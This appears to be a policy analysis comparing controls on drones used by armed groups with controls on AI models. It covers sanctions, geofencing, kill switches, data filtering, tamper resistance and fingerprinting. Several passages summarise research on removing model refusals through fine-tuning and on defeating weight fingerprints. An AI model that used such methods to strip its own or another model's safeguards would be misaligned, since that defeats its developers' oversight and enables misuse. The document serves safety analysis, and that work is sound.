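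The number of Houthi attacks is a poor guide to supply, because the group also pauses attacks for political reasons, as it did with shipping during the Gaza ceasefire in January 2025. The age of the weapons would be a better test, as it was for Islamic State's detonating cord. If the parts in newly fired drones got steadily older, the Houthis would probably be living off their stocks. The Houthi components that Conflict Armament Research examined cannot settle this, because they came from intercepted cargo, which would be fairly new even if navies had stopped most other shipments. Investigators would need parts from weapons that reached Yemen.

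### Sanctions and trials

Sanctions typically freeze a supplier's assets and forbid others to do business with it. On 5 November 2015 the US Treasury sanctioned a Lebanese drone distributor and its chief executive, alleging that the company had bought drones for Hezbollah, which the chief executive strongly denied. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) traced one of Islamic State's quadcopters to the same distributor. According to CAR, the distributor's sales records list deliveries to a Baghdad business until March 2016, four months after the sanctions. CAR found no evidence linking the alleged purchases for Hezbollah to Islamic State.

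In September 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned 32 people and companies and four ships over support for the Houthis, including suppliers in China. Governments told UNOCT that they valued sanctions as a deterrent, but none provided a measurement of their effect. A trading company is easy to replace, and sanctions can also fall on the wrong people, as probably happened to the two people who share names with the Turkish phone shop's owners.

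Prosecutors in Europe have recently focused on Hezbollah's buyers. In July 2024 German police arrested a Lebanese man in Lower Saxony whom federal prosecutors accused of buying drone parts, especially engines, for the group. Spanish police arrested three people in the Barcelona area that week, saying they had noticed companies buying large quantities of drone components, a warning sign that a distributor can see. They made three more arrests in Barcelona in April 2025, which suggests either that the first arrests missed part of the network or that new buyers had taken over. Hezbollah also had Iranian supplies and large stocks, and in October 2024 one of its drones killed four soldiers at an Israeli army base.

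The American cases have been closer to state supply. In December 2024 the US Justice Department charged two men over American technology for Iranian drone navigation systems. It said one of the systems had guided the drone that killed three American soldiers in Jordan that January, in an attack by an Iran-backed militia. Italy arrested one of the men at Washington's request but released him in January 2025, days after Iran freed an Italian journalist. In October 2025 a court in Virginia sentenced a Pakistani boat captain to 40 years in prison for carrying Iranian missile parts towards the Houthis. American forces had already stopped his boat in January 2024, so the trial removed an experienced smuggler but did not affect the shipment.

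These prosecutions have stopped some buyers and smugglers, but no public evidence shows that an armed group received fewer drones because of them. In the Danish case, police searches in 2014 only led Islamic State's organiser to find another buyer, and the convictions came after the group's drone campaign had collapsed.

### Accounts, rented computers and model sites

AI companies have similar controls. A developer can ban an account, a cloud company can check who is renting its computers, and a website that hosts models can remove a file.

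**Account bans.** OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. Like a count of seized drones, this figure doesn't show how many the company missed. The following month, Anthropic reported that in mid-September it had detected hackers, whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state, using its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims. By then the hackers had broken into a few of their targets.

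Banning an account stops further use of it but cannot undo what its owner has already done. Police could use the account's history to find the owner, and losing that person would hurt an armed group more than losing the account.

Identity checks could stop some users earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. This is closer to Skydio's approach than to an ordinary shop's. It does little against stolen access keys, because OpenAI has checked only the rightful owner.

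**Cloud companies.** In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training powerful AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The Biden administration left office a year later without finishing the rule. The reporting requirement would not have covered an armed group that rented eight chips to run a downloaded model, because the group would not be training one. The identity check would have been more useful, because investigators would have had a name to start from and providers could have asked why a customer with no visible business wanted a cluster of expensive chips.

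A customer who failed the check could also try a provider in a country the rule didn't cover, much as drone buyers can try another shop. Chips are scarcer and more expensive than quadcopters, so cloud companies have fewer large customers to watch. They can spot a suspicious customer more easily than a drone retailer can, but less easily than a maker of detonating cord, whose customers are nearly all mines and builders.

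When a website removes an AI model, users can upload it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. That July the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another site, Hugging Face. These models had nothing to do with armed groups, but they show how a popular file can stay available after a ban. Similarly, Meta asked websites in 2023 to take down leaked copies of its LLaMA model, but other copies kept circulating.

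Removing a model file works better when the hosting site catches it before many people have downloaded it. A hosting company could check new uploads for stolen weights, or for models trained on combat footage to find military vehicles. Once a file has been downloaded thousands of times, the site can still make it harder to find, which may deter casual users but not a group that has someone looking for it.

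## Do limits built into drones and models hold?

Refusing a sale or deleting a file from a website does not affect the drones and models that people already have. Some manufacturers and researchers therefore build limits into the product, so that they still apply if it reaches the wrong people. For example, a drone may be programmed not to take off in certain places, or a model may lack the knowledge needed for a dangerous task.

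A limit built into a drone or model has to hold against an owner who can open, alter and test the item for months, with help from anyone who has already solved the problem. Such help matters most with software, because one person who removes a model's safeguard can publish the altered copy for others to download without any skill, whereas rifle locks have to be removed one at a time.

### The no-fly zone over Mosul

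Geofencing software uses satellite positioning to stop a drone from flying in set areas. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced it in 2013, when few countries had clear rules for hobby pilots. In some areas the pilot saw only a warning and could dismiss it. In others the drone would not fly unless DJI's staff approved a request, which could take several days.

DJI added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria in late February 2017, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017). Iraqi forces were then fighting to retake Mosul. Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?* reported that DJI would not comment on whether a government had asked for the zones. Rassler cites a news report that the US-led coalition had tried to cover all of Mosul with a no-fly zone. The coalition may have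 asked DJI for the zones, but no one has confirmed this.

The zones did not stop Islamic State's drone campaign, which peaked after they appeared. The campaign might have been larger without them, but there is no count of the drones they kept on the ground. The group reportedly found ways around the restriction. Rassler wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the countermeasure worked, though he could mean either the zones or the group's response to them.

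When the group's drone flights did collapse, American officials credited air strikes in eastern Syria, as Hennigan reported.

DJI never expected geofencing to do much against fighters. Its spokesman Adam Lisberg told Vice that "we never designed it to be an enforcement mechanism" and that the company did not want an arms race with people who misused its drones. The zones also hindered lawful users, such as journalists in Iraq and Syria. Zones that worked perfectly would have grounded any Iraqi soldiers who flew the same drones.

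DJI has since replaced its hard limits with warnings, in the European Union in 2024, in the United States in early 2025 and in its remaining markets from 17 November 2025, according to DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). A pilot near an airport now sees a prominent warning and decides whether to fly. If the zones over Iraq and Syria were still in force in November 2025, they presumably became warnings too.

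DJI defended removing its no-fly zones by arguing that aviation authorities now had good digital maps and that the zones often conflicted with national rules. Emergency crews with official permission to fly sometimes waited hours or days for an unlock code. US law allowed the change because the Federal Aviation Administration does not require geofencing, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, warned of a potentially enormous effect on pilots who know little about airspace rules, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

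Schulman's warning is about careless pilots, the people the old zones probably stopped most often. Removing such a weak obstacle makes little difference to an armed group that wants to bomb an outpost.

### Identification and remote disabling

Remote identification is a signal that a drone sends in flight, like a number plate that people can read from a distance. The United States and the European Union both require it for many drones. China's version is more demanding, according to *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China* (2026), a paper China presented to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. China had 3.28 million registered drones in 2025, and they flew more than 45.3 million hours that year.

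The Chinese standard, which took effect on 1 May 2026, requires a drone to report its identity, position and speed and the location of its controller. The drone must send this information simultaneously over a network to the authorities and by a short-range signal that ordinary phones can receive. Fixed receivers can pick up the signal from more than 3 kilometres away in good conditions. Owners of older drones can attach a module weighing less than 35 grams, and every drone within the standard's scope must comply fully by May 2029.

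The controller's location is the most useful part for police or soldiers, because it leads them to the pilot. But someone has to receive the signal, and northern Mali does not have China's mobile networks or receivers. Soldiers with portable receivers could find any fighter flying an unaltered drone, though fighters with receivers could also find soldiers flying commercial drones. In March 2022 Ukraine's government complained that Russian forces were locating its pilots with DJI's detection equipment. DJI denied helping either side and suspended sales in both countries the next month.

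A second Chinese standard, in force since the same day, is closer to a remote off switch. A drone must not work before its owner activates it under their real name, or after deactivation, according to China Daily's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025). DJI's *China Compliance Sample*, a page for software developers, describes a similar earlier rule, under which a drone bought and activated after 1 January 2024 cannot take off normally in mainland China until its owner registers it. Chinascope's *China Announces Mandates of National Real-Name Registration and Identification of Civilian Drones* adds that makers must protect the identification system against tampering. Each drone will also need a unique product code from January 2027, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. These codes could make shops' sales records more useful.

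The China Daily report does not specify who may deactivate a drone or whether they can do it remotely. It also does not mention exports, which matter most for armed groups outside China.

If exported drones had carried such a switch, the manufacturer could have disabled the rest of the shipment once investigators had traced an Islamic State quadcopter to the Dubai shop. But that would also have disabled honest customers' drones, and the trace came too late to affect the campaign. A switch would be more useful after a theft from an army or police store, when the owner has a list of serial numbers and can report them the same day.

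None of these limits applies to a drone that an armed group builds from parts, as Myanmar's resistance does. Stricter rules for finished drones could encourage more groups to build their own, although that takes more skill than buying a quadcopter.

### Locks on missiles and captured drones

Governments considered built-in locks for weapons long before consumer drones were common. Portable anti-aircraft missiles were the obvious candidate, because one person can carry a missile and bring down an airliner. In November 2002 attackers fired two at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa in Kenya, and both missed. The following June the G8, a group of large economies, agreed to examine whether new missiles could have launch controls to prevent unauthorised use. That December the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement called for such features in new designs as the technology became available, provided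 they did not make the missile less effective for its lawful user.

A soldier may have only seconds to fire a missile at an aircraft, so a lock that needs a code or a working electronic link could get him killed. An army would also have to distribute codes to its units without letting them leak, and a corrupt officer who sells a missile could sell the code with it.

A lock on new missiles would not affect the old ones. American officials estimated that Libya had acquired about 20,000 portable missiles before its government fell in 2011, and most dated from before the G8 discussion. If they last as long as recovered rifles often do, locked missiles would take decades to replace them. The Wassenaar guidelines also recommend a simpler measure, storing the missile and its reusable firing unit in different places. A thief who breaks into one store then can't get a complete weapon, but the measure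 no longer helps once a soldier has both parts.

A newer version of the problem is that a captured military drone may contain an AI model its owner does not want copied. The owner can program the drone to erase the model after a crash or a long loss of contact, but if the trigger is too sensitive, a few minutes of jamming could ruin a working drone. The owner can also encrypt the model and keep the key only in temporary memory, which empties when the power fails. Encryption protects a shot-down drone better, because the wreck may be unable to run an erasure program.

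Armies publish little about these measures, so outsiders cannot judge how often they work. Press reports in 2025 said some Ukrainian drones carried malware meant to damage the equipment of anyone who tried to reuse them. Iran captured an advanced American surveillance drone, the RQ-170, in 2011, and Israel said that an Iranian drone it shot down in 2018 was a copy. Copying an airframe does not prove that Iranian engineers read the software, and few armed groups have a comparable aircraft industry. Erasing the model would deny such a group the guidance software, but the group could still salvage the motors, batteries and camera.

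### Filtering the training data

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot remotely disable the model later. But the developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for a new owner to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. As a stand-in for real weapons knowledge, they used biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

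The researchers first searched the training texts for a list of specialised terms. In the stricter version, they removed every text that contained two or more of these terms, about 8.4 per cent of the main collection. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged texts and kept those that were ordinary science. This check took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

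The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but scored close to chance on the harder test of the forbidden subject. The researchers then tried to reteach the subject with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, researchers had undone such safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

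O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of further training is not many for a determined owner. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, because the collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use forbidden information when a user supplied it with the question. A second safeguard reduced this, but no version withstood further training combined with supplied text. The weakness to supplied text matters less because a person who already has the text can read it without the model.

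Newer results suggest that filtering improves as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as the forbidden subject and blocked individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, understood medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. The model answered medical exam questions at roughly chance level and lost a little ability in biology, but none in other subjects. Restoring its medical knowledge would take about 13 times as much text as restoring knowledge removed from a finished model by a leading method.

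The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes useful knowledge, as the small loss in biology suggests, and this loss grows as the dangerous subject overlaps more with ordinary ones. Knowledge of a particular pathogen is found in a limited set of specialised texts. Most of what an insurgent group might want from a model is much more general, such as translation, persuasive writing or help with programming, and no developer would remove that. Similarly, an image-recognition model trained without pictures of lorries would be useless to a traffic engineer. Filtering is therefore a promising defence against the rarest and worst requests, but would barely affect a group's daily work.

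### Training a model to resist alteration

Another method leaves the knowledge in the model but trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests even after someone alters its weights. Some versions simulate an attack during training and reward the model for staying safe afterwards. Others try to disrupt the model's internal processing whenever a harmful subject comes up.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 models, five of which had defences against tampering. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An alteration counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test, because a model that complies but can no longer reason poses little threat. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of alteration. Preliminary tests on two larger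 models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave no sign that larger models resist alteration better.

The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models. None of the defences held against full-strength attempts, and several were expensive:

| Defence | Effect on ordinary performance | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| TAR (developers' own version) | General test score fell from about 45 to 18 per cent | Worst harmfulness score fell by 0.12 |
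| CTRL and T-Vaccine (on Llama models) | Score fell from 38–46 to 7–9 per cent, no better than guessing | Average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more |
| Booster (tuned, on one Qwen model) | Smaller losses than with default settings in most tests | Score after a weak attempt fell from 0.56 to 0.07 |

Part of TAR's loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Booster's result is the most encouraging, though it applies only to a brief attempt with few harmful examples. Booster did little against a serious attempt, and on another model it cut the score after a weak attempt only from 0.56 to 0.41.

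Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may remove some safeguards by accident. A defence that survives only mild changes would protect such companies, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the refusals.

### Marking weights so that a copy can be traced

A mark in a model can show whose copy leaked, but it does not prevent misuse. The owner usually trains the model to give unusual replies to secret questions, then tests a suspicious copy with those questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 such marks to a model with 8 billion parameters without a significant loss of ability. Earlier methods damaged the model after a few hundred marks, or used nonsense questions that a thief could easily filter out.

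Many marks are useful because each customer can receive a different set, and because the owner may have to assume that a mark is public once he has used it. They also make false accusations unlikely. The researchers chose each secret reply at random from three sensible but uncommon options, so an unmarked model should give the right one at most a third of the time. If the owner tries *M* questions and more than *m* replies match, the probability that the model is innocent of carrying his marks is at most

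exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/3)²).

The chance that an unmarked model would produce more than 60 matches on 100 questions is less than one in a million.

The owner has to trade the marks' durability against the model's quality. One version of the model kept 97 per cent of its 1,024 marks after ordinary further training but scored 58.0 on a general benchmark. Another version, made with extra steps to protect the model's abilities, kept 77 per cent and scored 61.1. Either would leave plenty of marks for a trace. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks mostly survived both further training and compression, which shrinks a model's file.

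Marks are harder to protect against deliberate removal. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025) defeated ten recent marking schemes while keeping the models useful. Finding a mark is therefore good evidence for the owner, but failing to find one does not clear a suspect.

Tracing also requires someone to query the copy. If a company sells access to a stolen model, the model's owner can pose as a customer and query it. The owner can't do this when a fighter runs the model on his own laptop. If police seize the laptop, investigators can test the model directly or compare its weights with known ones. Such comparisons tend to become less reliable when the model has been heavily altered, according to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026).

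Marking each copy suits a closed model that a developer shares with a few partners, as Mistral did before its leak in 2024. A partner who knows that its copy is uniquely marked has a reason to guard it. Marking does not create that incentive for an open-weight model, because everyone downloads the same file.

### Closed models and staged access

Built-in limits look weak compared with the control a developer has over a closed model, which it loses once the weights are public, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Rathi and Radford point out that users also get past filters on hosted models, sometimes cheaply. But the developer can fix a hosted filter when it learns of a failure.

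Staged access is a middle course between closed and open release, in which a developer first gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and then gives more people access. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published larger versions over nine months and released the full one in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was far less capable than today's models, so its release is little guide to how dangerous they are.

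What the first users receive matters more than the order of the stages. A developer can withdraw hosted access, as Anthropic did when it shut the contractors out of Mythos Preview, but it cannot take back model files once it has handed them over, as Meta handed over LLaMA's.

Filtering could make staged access more precise. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model without a dangerous subject and keep that knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users could consult through the model. A vaccine researcher would get full help, but a stranger could not get the knowledge by talking the model out of its refusals, and a thief who copied the weights would not have it either. The company would still have to vet users, and a sympathiser among those it trusted could pass on the answers.

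### Who the limits stop

The results for drones and models point to much the same dividing line between users:

| User | With a drone | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Careless owner | A warning or a blocked take-off can prevent an accident | Filtered knowledge stays out; refusals may weaken by accident |
| Thief in a hurry | A locked drone may be useless that day | A copied file works at once unless the owner encrypted it |
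| Unskilled fighter on his own | Has to fly within the factory's limits | Gets refusals until he finds an altered copy |
| Approved customer tempted to leak | His registration may identify him | A mark may identify him |
| Group with a technician or an experienced ally | Removes the limits or builds without them | Alters the model or downloads an altered one |

JNIM and Islamic State's branches belong mostly in the last row, since they already modify commercial drones, can learn from allies and have time to prepare between attacks. Built-in limits are more likely to stop a lone attacker who has a new quadcopter and plans to strike next week, or a looter who finds a drone in an abandoned base. Some of these people would give up, and others would have to ask for help, which would give police another chance to notice them.

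For everyone else, a limit mainly causes delay, and how much the delay matters depends on the item. An onboard model trained to recognise last year's vehicles may be out of date by the time someone extracts it, so a lock that holds for a few months could be enough. An open-weight language model remains useful for years, and one skilled person can unlock it for everybody. Filtering the training data is the most promising limit there, because anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge must first collect it.
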